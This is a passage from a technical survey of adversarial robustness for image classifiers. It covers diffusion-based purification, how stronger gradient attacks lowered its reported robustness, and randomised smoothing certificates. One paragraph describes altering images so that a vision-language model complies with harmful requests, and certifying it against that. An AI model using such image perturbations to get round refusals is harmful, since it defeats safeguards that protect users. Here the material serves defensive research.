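A classifier, however, adds up evidence over the whole image. If the attack shifts all 3,072 values of a small image by 0.063, its $\ell_2$ length is 3.5. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.34 along that direction, so the attack still stands out by about ten standard deviations to a network that responds to the pattern. The noise alone therefore can't have removed the attack, so most of the removal must come from the denoising.

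### Why the defence is hard to test

To get the gradient through the whole system, a white-box attacker must backpropagate through every denoising step. The usual method stores the intermediate results of each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB. Their attack on CIFAR-10 is also slow because it takes 200 PGD steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image. With 100 denoising steps, each gradient requires 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the diffusion model. Because this takes so much computation, both groups measured robust accuracy on 512 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of that size has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

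Most earlier evaluations avoided the cost with BPDA, the kind of substitute gradient that Raff and colleagues used against BaRT. Write $g$ for the purifier, $f$ for the classifier and $J_g$ for the matrix of derivatives of $g$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)=J_g(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

BPDA runs the real purifier in the forward pass but replaces $J_g$ with something simpler in the backward pass. As *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) explains, the simplest choice is to assume $g(x)\approx x$ and use the identity matrix. The attacker then needs only the classifier's gradient at the purified image.

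This works well if the purifier leaves small changes nearly unaltered, but diffusion models don't. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that with the random noise held fixed, the purifier shrinks a typical small change to about a quarter of its size. Changes that resemble the natural variation between images are preserved much better. BPDA's gradient doesn't indicate which changes are preserved, so an attacker who relies on it probably uses much of the allowed perturbation on patterns that the purifier removes.

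Nie and colleagues knew that a serious test needed the full gradient, so they used the *adjoint method*, which computes it by solving a second equation along the denoising path and needs only constant memory. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead removed the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which they call a *surrogate process*, and computed the gradient directly through those steps. This gradient is also approximate, but it reflects what the purifier does to small changes, and using fewer steps may make it less random.

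The table gives the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. All the results are for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and all the attacks used EOT.

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Tested by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity substitute (BPDA) | PGD | Lee and Kim | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | PGD | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
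| Surrogate process | AutoAttack | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| Surrogate process | PGD | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint gradients with surrogate ones, while keeping PGD and EOT fixed, lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy by 27.5 points. AutoAttack was a weaker attack than plain PGD, as it had been against random transformations. Adversarially trained networks of the same size kept about 66% accuracy under PGD at the same perturbation limit, so DiffPure, which had appeared to outperform adversarial training, was about 19 points behind it.

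Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 40.93% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier. Lee and Kim found 38.71% under PGD with EOT. But to save time, they used only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, a tenth of the number on CIFAR-10, so the small drop is weak evidence that DiffPure is more robust on large images than on small ones.

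### Design choices that a weak attack had favoured

A weak test can also lead designers to prefer the wrong defence. The method in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) steers the denoising towards the original input, to keep more of its content. Lee and Kim compared three versions of it on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255:

| Steering | Accuracy without attack | Under BPDA | Under PGD with EOT |
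|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| By squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| By structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Steering by structural similarity removes nearly all the protection, as the last column shows, because the original input is the attacked image and steering towards it puts the attack back. The first two columns alone make it look like the best choice, since it gains six points on ordinary images and loses almost nothing.

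Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than separately. Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked using the surrogate gradients. An adversarially trained network had 69.03% accuracy under attack on its own, 58.24% with a purifier that used 100 noise steps, and 52.97% with one that used 200.

They then tried purifying the same image many times and averaging the predictions. With 200 noise steps and 40 runs, accuracy on ordinary images rose by 8.17 points, recovering some of the accuracy lost to the noise, but robust accuracy stayed about the same.

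Lee and Kim's defence purifies the image eight times, starting with little noise and increasing it in later rounds. It kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, nine points more than DiffPure at the same $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't build one for the new defence. The objection is a good one, because DiffPure's accuracy fell a long way once someone else attacked it.

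Robust accuracy falls much further if the attacker controls the random numbers. Liu and Wei cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which DiffPure's robust accuracy was only 16.8%. They list this figure after results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but don't restate its setting, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the results in the first table. In Liu and Wei's own test, on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, a similar purifier kept 23.7% robust accuracy under PGD when the random draws were fixed in advance and known to the attacker.

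### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei's test is part of an attempt to explain where the protection comes from. They found that the purifier moved attacked images further from the clean ones, not back towards them as one might expect. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 to 3.64.

Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Liu and Wei purified one clean image with many different draws, the results lay about 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the draw and varied the input within a radius of about 1, the results lay only 0.24 from their centre. Each draw, in other words, carries the whole neighbourhood of an image to a new place and squeezes it together there. Liu and Wei call the squeezing *compression*, and measure it for a small change $\eta$ by

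$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|g(x+\eta;r)-g(x;r)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

They illustrate the cause with data that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. Denoising moves an image towards more probable images. In a direction where the data have variance $\sigma_i^2$, one step of size $h$ moves the value $x_i$ to $x_i-h(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i^2$. Two inputs that differ by $\eta_i$ in this direction then differ by

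$$\Big(1-\frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)\eta_i.$$

With $h=0.01$, each step preserves 99% of the difference along a direction with variance 1 and half of it along a direction with variance 0.02. After ten steps, 90% of the difference remains in the first direction and 0.1% in the second. Real diffusion models are more complicated, but Liu and Wei observed the same pattern in them: changes that take an image away from natural images shrink, while changes that lead from one plausible image to another mostly remain.

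If this is the source of the protection, we should be able to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. A compression rate of 0.231 shrinks a change of 8 brightness levels to about 1.8 levels, so the prediction is the classifier's own robust accuracy against changes of that size. The table compares these predictions with PGD results on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty=8/255$. The attack runs for 100 steps, and the attacker knows the random draws.

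| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

These results are good evidence for the compression account. The purifier that skips the noise-adding stage does best, which fits the calculation for $t^*=0.1$ above but is hard to reconcile with the idea that added noise overwhelms the attack. The two largest predictions are somewhat too high. One likely reason is that Liu and Wei measured compression with random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the changes that shrink least.

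There is less evidence for larger images. Liu and Wei made predictions for ImageNet but left them for others to test. They did measure robust accuracy of 29.5% on ImageNet when the attacker knew the random draws and could make $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255. But they used BPDA, which had led to greatly overstated robustness on CIFAR-10, so the true figure could be much lower.

Liu and Wei's account of the randomness is less convincing. The first purifier in the table kept 59.3% under PGD with EOT when the attacker did not know the random draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew them. They attribute the difference to *gradient masking*, meaning that the defence hides useful gradients without making the classifier more robust. They point out that the change found by EOT had a correlation of only 0.17 with the change that works best against the actual draw.

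But an attacker who has to act before the draw can't use the change that works best against it. The low correlation shows how much knowing the draw would help, not that EOT missed a better change for an attacker who doesn't know it. Some of the difference may still come from a failure of the search. Liu and Wei expect EOT with many more draws to align better with the best attack and so lower the measured accuracy. Any protection that remained after the best possible search would be real as long as the draws stayed secret, but their experiments can't separate it from the failures of the search.

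Räber and colleagues tested deterministic defences, which leave EOT nothing to average. They put learned image compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked them with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 34.50% with a compressor called CRDR set to restore realistic detail, 16.30% with CRDR set to restore less, and 5.19% with JPEG compression. Discarding information in a file is different from squeezing a neighbourhood of images together, so this isn't a direct test of Liu and Wei's account. It does suggest that a repair step can give some protection without randomness, and that it helps if the repaired image looks natural. However, the attacks generally used only ten PGD steps, and a longer search might find more successful attacks.

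### More noise in 2026

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use more noise in *NADD*. Their defence reached 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255, which they present as a record. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with the 0.34 calculated above for DiffPure. So much noise would normally wipe out the picture, so NADD recovers it by mixing each denoising step with a pull towards a point near the original input. The point lies in a random direction from the input, at a random distance between two limits. The sampler can also add extra noise during the denoising.

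The pull towards the original input has the same weakness as the steering methods, because that input may contain the attack. Nguyen and colleagues therefore switch the pull off once the noise has fallen to a set level, which was 0.585 in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. When they left it on to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. This suggests that the huge initial noise contributes less to the defence than the name "Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence" implies, because the input keeps influencing the result until the noise falls to 0.585. Only the denoising below that level runs without the pull, and DiffPure with 100 to 200 noise steps starts from a similar level, between about 0.34 and 0.72.

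NADD does run faster. It needs at most 38 denoising steps and takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with about 4 seconds for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's eight-round defence. Its shorter chain of denoising steps also lets an evaluator compute full gradients without a surrogate.

The record is doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues claim a lead of 2.07 points over Lee and Kim's defence, which is about one standard error for 512 images. The two figures also come from different attacks, because Nguyen and colleagues list Lee and Kim's 42.15% as an AutoAttack result, but Lee and Kim measured it with PGD and EOT. NADD's accuracy depends heavily on which of these attacks is used. On CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, its accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with EOT. A similar difference on ImageNet would exceed the claimed lead.

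The attacks on NADD were adaptive only in that they took gradients through the purifier and averaged over 20 draws. They were not designed to target the pull towards the input or the point at which it stops. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed to do so to future work, so 44.23% is an upper estimate that no one has yet tried hard to lower.

Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used PGD with EOT to create adversarial images against one public diffusion purifier, then tested those images on eight other purifiers that the attack had not queried. With $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255, the average attack success rate was 80.4%. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, and the average includes simple filters and JPEG compression as well as five diffusion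 purifiers, none of which was NADD.

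## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee from votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote over them, and one can prove how far a small change to the input can shift that vote. Diffusion purifiers also add Gaussian noise, but they lost robust accuracy each time someone found a better way to attack them, and nothing in their design limits how much more they can lose.

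Write $f$ for the base classifier and $\varepsilon$ for the noise, whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big].$$

Suppose that $f$ gives the label $A$ to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$, and that $p$ is more than one half. Then, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), $g$ returns $A$ for every input $x+\delta$ with

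$$\|\delta\|_2 < R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius $R$ is about 1.16. A change of $\ell_2$ length 1 can shift one pixel value in a photograph by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

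Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee for the same procedure. They used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on any one person's record, with pixel values in place of records. Another group then used information theory to prove a larger radius. Both radii were smaller than the one given by Cohen and colleagues' formula, which is the largest that $p$ alone can justify.

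### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

The noisy copies of $x$ form a Gaussian cloud centred on $x$. If an attacker adds $\delta$, the copies form an identical cloud centred on $x+\delta$, and the two clouds overlap. $f$ returns the same answer at a given point whichever cloud the point came from, so the attacker can only change how often each point is sampled.

To see by how much, take a point $z$ and let $t$ be its distance from $x$ measured along the direction of $\delta$. Dividing the density of the shifted cloud at $z$ by the density of the original one gives

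$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|\,(t-\|\delta\|/2)}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Only $t$ matters, because the clouds differ only in the direction of $\delta$. Points far in that direction become more common, and points on the other side of $x$ become rarer.

We know that $f$ returns $A$ on a share $p$ of the original cloud, but not where in the cloud it does so. In the worst case for the defender, $f$ returns $A$ on the points that the attack makes rarest relative to the original cloud, which are those with the smallest $t$, up to the cutoff that gives a share of $p$. Any other arrangement with the same share would leave out some points below the cutoff and include a set above it with the same total probability in the original cloud. Swapping the two sets would keep the share at $p$ in the original cloud but lower it in the shifted one, so no other arrangement is worse. The same reasoning lies behind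 the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two probability distributions apart.

The worst base classifier is thus a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the rest is arithmetic. In the original cloud, $t$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the cutoff that gives $A$ the share $p$ is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the shifted cloud, the mean of $t$ is $\|\delta\|$, and the share below the same cutoff is

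$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the theorem. In the example with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the share of $A$ to as low as 91%, and a change of length 1 to as low as 63%. At length 1.16, the share may fall to one half.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a network of any size or design. Other certification methods trace the possible effects of an input change through the network's layers, and in 2019 none of them worked at the scale of ImageNet.

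If the base classifier is linear, the smoothed classifier is identical to it, and $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary. Real networks aren't linear, so their smoothed versions may withstand larger changes than the certificate covers. Proving this would require knowing more about the network than its votes on noisy copies of $x$.

A deployed system may receive an image that an attacker has already changed, and it has no clean copy to certify. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the received image has a certified radius of 1.16 and the attacker's change is smaller than that, the clean image lies within the radius and gets the same label. The attack therefore did not change the label, although the label may be wrong for both images.

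### More than two labels

So far all labels other than $A$ have counted as one. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the top label and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of every other label, the general form of the theorem gives

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The proof must also account for the runner-up's share, which the attack raises in the worst case to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ while lowering the share of $A$. The two shares are equal when $\|\delta\|=R$. Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ gives the two-class formula, because $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

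The general form helps when the votes are scattered across several labels. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, the top label has 45% of the votes, and no other label has more than 20%. The two-class formula certifies nothing because 45% is less than half, but the general one gives a radius of about 0.18.

Most researchers use the two-class formula anyway, since it needs an estimate of only one probability. The general formula needs bounds that hold for several labels at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of classes. On ImageNet, the rate for each class is then a thousandth of the total, which makes the bounds looser. They propose pooling rare labels and correcting only for the number of groups.

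### Prediction, certification and abstention

Nobody can compute a real network's vote probabilities exactly, so the defender has to estimate them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use separate procedures for predicting a label and for certifying a radius.

The system predicts by classifying $n$ noisy copies of the input and comparing the counts of the two most frequent labels. It returns the top label if a lead of that size would be very unlikely between two equally probable labels. Otherwise it *abstains*, giving no answer. If 100 votes are split between two labels, the top label needs at least 67 at an error rate of $\alpha=0.001$. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, and 65% of these predictions were correct.

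An attacker can exploit abstention. A change slightly shorter than $R$ can't make another label win, but it may bring the vote so close to even that 100 noisy copies aren't enough to identify the winner, so the classifier abstains. The certificate doesn't rule this out, and for a car approaching a stop sign, getting no answer could be nearly as bad as getting a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues note that one could certify a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a chosen margin.

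To certify an image, the system works as follows:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate $A$.
2. Classify a much larger number of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for $A$.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound $p$ that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return $A$ with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

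Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label chosen for its high count in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the smallest probability for the label at which a count at least this high would still occur with probability $\alpha$. If 990 of 1,000 votes agree, the estimate is 99% but the bound is only about 97.6%, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the certified radius is 0.99 instead of 1.16. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes agree, the radius is just under 1.15.

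The error rate applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 test images, up to ten on average could receive a radius that is too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results approximate certified accuracies, though they found that correcting for these errors makes a negligible difference.

### The limit set by the number of votes

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that $p$ is 1. If the true probability is $p$, then $n$ votes all agree with probability $p^n$. This drops below $\alpha$ once $p$ is less than $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the best available lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the radius can't exceed

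$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\alpha=0.001$ this gives:

| Votes, all for the same label | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues give a round figure of about $10^5$ samples for a radius of $4\sigma$, but the formula requires roughly 218,000.

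The limit holds even for a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, which no perturbation can change. It explains why, in plots of certified accuracy against radius, the curve declines gradually and then drops abruptly to zero at the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify.

### Noise level, accuracy and radius

For a given $p$, the radius $R$ is proportional to $\sigma$, so more noise increases both the radius and the sampling limit. But it also hides more of the picture, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and $p$ falls. With 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is 0.95 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 3.81 at $\sigma=1$, but fewer images get the right label at $\sigma=1$.

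Cohen and colleagues measured this on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier. They list the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The noise level in the third row is probably a misprint. With $\sigma=0.5$ and the paper's standard 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is 1.91, so a radius of 2.0 must have needed more noise. The accuracy without attack would then be lower.

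These were the first certificates of useful size for full ImageNet photographs since the looser ones of Lécuyer and colleagues. On smaller images, where other certification methods also worked, smoothing a 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy than the strongest competitor at every radius. Cohen and colleagues also smoothed a network as small as the competitor's, and it still did better at all but the smallest radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues' original method, on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$, had a certified accuracy of 51.8% at radius 0.25, 41.4% at 0.5 and 21.8% at 1.0.

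All these networks were trained on noisy images. The theorem doesn't require this, but a network trained without noise is nearly useless for voting. In tests by Lin and colleagues with $\sigma=0.5$, an ordinary network had a correct and confirmed majority on only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of ImageNet images. Training with noise raised the figures to 63.4% and 56.5%.

Gao and colleagues found that such training removes much of the protection that a single random change gives. In smoothing, it creates the protection, because the certificate depends on $p$, and $p$ can be high only if the base classifier gives the same label to most of the noisy copies. A base classifier that ignored the noise at every input would have to give every image the same label, because Gaussian noise can turn any image into any other. The network has to be stable around photographs, and the votes measure how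 stable it is.

A defender who doesn't want to retrain can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as the base classifier. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a diffusion model followed by a large vision transformer. Diffusion purification uses the same combination, but without the vote and the proof. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 votes, the pair's certified accuracy was 55.2% at radius 0.25, 51.6% at 0.5 and 48.2% at 0.75. A ResNet-50 trained on noise reached 53.6%, 47.6% and 41.1% with 2,000 votes. The larger model helps most at larger radii. At radius 0, the larger model had a certified majority on 91.8% of images but the right label on only 59.4%, so the certified majority was for the wrong label on about a third of images.

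Deterministic certificates, which need no sampling, have also improved but still trail smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite 41.2% at radius 0.14 for LipNeXt-2B, a deterministic method from 2026, compared with 56.1% for the smoothed ResNet-50.

Higher figures exist, and they are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues list UCAN, a 2025 method by Hong and colleagues, at 50.1% for radius 1.0 on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10, more than three times the 21.8% of the original method. UCAN uses asymmetric noise, which can be stronger on some pixel values than on others. If value $i$ gets noise of standard deviation $\sigma_i$, one can divide each value by its $\sigma_i$ and apply the theorem as before. The result is that the label stays the same as long as

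$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p)^2 .$$

This region is an ellipsoid, and the smallest $\sigma_i$ sets the radius of the largest ball inside it. A comparison with ordinary smoothing is fair only if the quoted radius is that of the ball. Accepting the jump on CIFAR-10 without checking which radius was quoted would be rash.

### The cost of certifying, and the effect of using fewer votes

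Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a graphics card from 2018, with nearly all of that time spent on 100,000 passes through the network. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying the 50,000 images usually used to test ImageNet classifiers would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. This is why Cohen and colleagues based their results on 500 images. Certification takes far longer on small devices, and Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a compact network.

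The computation needed for certification matters less if certificates are only used to test a classifier before deployment, because the deployed system can then predict from 100 votes. It is prohibitive when each incoming image needs its own certificate on the spot.

An obvious remedy is to take fewer votes and accept a smaller radius. The guarantee remains intact, because the Clopper–Pearson bound takes the sample size into account. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, worked out how much radius this costs. A vote share estimated from $n$ samples has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and they derive that the average radius is about

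$$1-1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

times what it would be with unlimited votes, where $z_\alpha$ is 3.29 for $\alpha=0.001$. The formula assumes that the top label gets at least 70% of the votes on nearly all inputs. It predicts that 100 votes give 49% of the radius that 10,000 votes would give.

Seferis and colleagues tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a *vision-language model*, which takes an image and a text and replies in text. Such a model may refuse a harmful request accompanied by an ordinary picture but comply if an attacker has altered the picture. Replies vary endlessly, so they must be sorted into classes before they can be counted as votes. They added noise to the picture, kept the text fixed, and had another language model, Gemma 2, label each reply as harmful or harmless. A certificate then guarantees that no change to the picture within the radius will turn a harmless majority into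 a harmful one.

With $\sigma=0.5$, 100 votes gave about 60% of the radius reached with 1,000 votes and about half of that reached with 10,000, close to the prediction. Certified accuracy fell less, by around 10% and 15% respectively. Because the noisy copies can run in parallel, 100 votes took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics cards, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000. Seferis and colleagues describe this as "minimal loss", which is hard to reconcile with halving the radius. Still, a chat service may be better served by a certificate with half the radius that takes only three seconds.

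A complication is that the judge makes mistakes. If it errs at the same rate $\epsilon$ on both kinds of reply, the share $q$ of replies that it labels harmless relates to the true share $p$ by

$$p=\frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

For $q$ above one half and $\epsilon$ below it, $p$ is at least $q$, so ignoring the judge's mistakes is safe. This depends on the judge making both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Suppose instead that it labels every harmless reply correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless. If 45% of replies are truly harmless, it will label 56% as harmless, and the certificate will wrongly indicate that most replies are harmless. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the text.

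Other methods keep the guarantee for each image and stop voting early when the result is clear. In tests by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10, two of these methods used an average of 5,883 and 7,281 votes per image instead of 10,000. Reducing the votes further requires giving up part of the guarantee.

### Replacing the votes with an estimate

RRISE, a method from Park and colleagues, trains a second network, the *surrogate*, to predict the outcome of the vote. It first runs the full vote on every training image. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training adjusts its last layer until its output on the clean image matches the vote shares. In use, a single pass through the surrogate gives a label and an estimate $q$ of that label's vote share.

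The estimate $q$ may be too high, so *conformal calibration* subtracts a safety margin $m$ from it. The procedure runs the real vote again on a set of calibration images and measures how far $q$ exceeds the lower bound from the votes. It sets $m$ large enough to cover the excess on a chosen proportion of these images, and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q-m)$. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the corrected estimate will be too high no more often than the chosen proportion allows.

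RRISE certified 70.26% of CIFAR-10 images with the right label at some positive radius, compared with 70.88% using 10,000 real votes. On Tiny ImageNet, which had the largest images in the test, the figures were 27.43% and 27.98%. The preparation saves as much computation as it uses after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images.

The guarantee is much weaker than these close results suggest. Ordinary smoothing limits the error rate for every image, whereas RRISE limits only the average over images, so its errors may all fall on one kind of image. The main experiments also permitted an error rate of 25% for both RRISE and the real votes, while Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. Park and colleagues tried stricter rates of 10%, 5% and 1% in an appendix.

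Calibration also doesn't cover images altered by an attacker, because it applies only to images that resemble the calibration set. Suppose RRISE computes a correct radius for a clean photograph. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every altered version within that radius. But the deployed system instead runs the surrogate, an ordinary network that processes the altered image only once. The theorem doesn't rule out that PGD could make the surrogate output a wrong label and a large radius.

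The *proxy certificates* of Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with this problem. The user fixes a radius $r$ in advance and only needs to know whether to trust the label at that radius. The system takes the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies. It then makes one more noisy copy and approves the label if the network's score for that label on the new copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to a false approval, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the system rarely approves the labels of those images.

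Because the approval itself depends on Gaussian noise, the argument about two overlapping clouds also limits how far an attacker can raise its probability. To keep false approvals under attack below a rate $\alpha$, the calibration has to keep them below

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

on images without an attack. For $\alpha=5\%$ and $\sigma=0.5$ this is 2.7% at radius 0.14 and 0.4% at radius 0.5, so larger radii need a much stricter threshold. The cost shows in the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

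| Radius | Full certificate, 2,000 passes | Proxy certificate, 51 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

At radius 0.75, calibration would have to establish a false-approval rate below 0.083%. The rule for setting the threshold counts one false approval as a precaution, so calibration on 500 images can't establish a rate below 0.2%, which probably explains the empty cell. A heavier calibration with 20,000 noisy copies per image makes that radius reachable. Another option is to run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At radius 0.14, this recovers all of the full certificate's approvals and takes 829 passes on average.

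The guarantee is that, at most 5% of the time over many future images, the system will approve a label that an attack has changed. It covers every change within the radius, but the 5% is an average over images, so the rate can be higher for particular classes. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't choose which images arrive. An attacker who can look for vulnerable images and submit only those could succeed far more often. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate, where a bounded share of errors does little harm.

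Lin and colleagues try to avoid the votes by calculation instead of learning. Their method, *Laplace-bridged smoothing*, passes the clean image through the network once and computes how the class scores respond to tiny changes in the input. It then treats this response as linear for the noise too, so that Gaussian noise on the image becomes Gaussian noise on the scores. A standard formula, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes almost no time. The method counts how often each label has the highest probability and uses the count in the Clopper–Pearson bound and the formula for $R$.

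This cut the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi, the time fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues also report the highest certified accuracies in their CIFAR-10 comparison, 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at 1.0, using a network not trained on noise.

The method doesn't preserve the formal guarantee, although they state that it does. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. Their theorem bounds only one part of this difference, the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, and only when the scores vary little. The method also assumes that the network responds linearly, which is an approximation for small noise, but with $\sigma=0.5$ the noise on a CIFAR-10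 image has a length of about 28.

A certificate at radius 0 means only that the right label wins a majority of the noisy copies. In the paper's own results at $\sigma=0.5$, Laplace-bridged smoothing gives this certificate to 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but counting actual votes, apparently on the same network, confirmed a majority for only 8.4%. With 100,000 votes, sampling error can hide a majority only if it is within about half a percentage point of an even split, so it can't plausibly explain the gap. The method therefore reports a majority that direct counting did not find on at least 77% of the images, and the radii it derives from those majorities are unproven.

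## Whether the unpredictable draw itself protects

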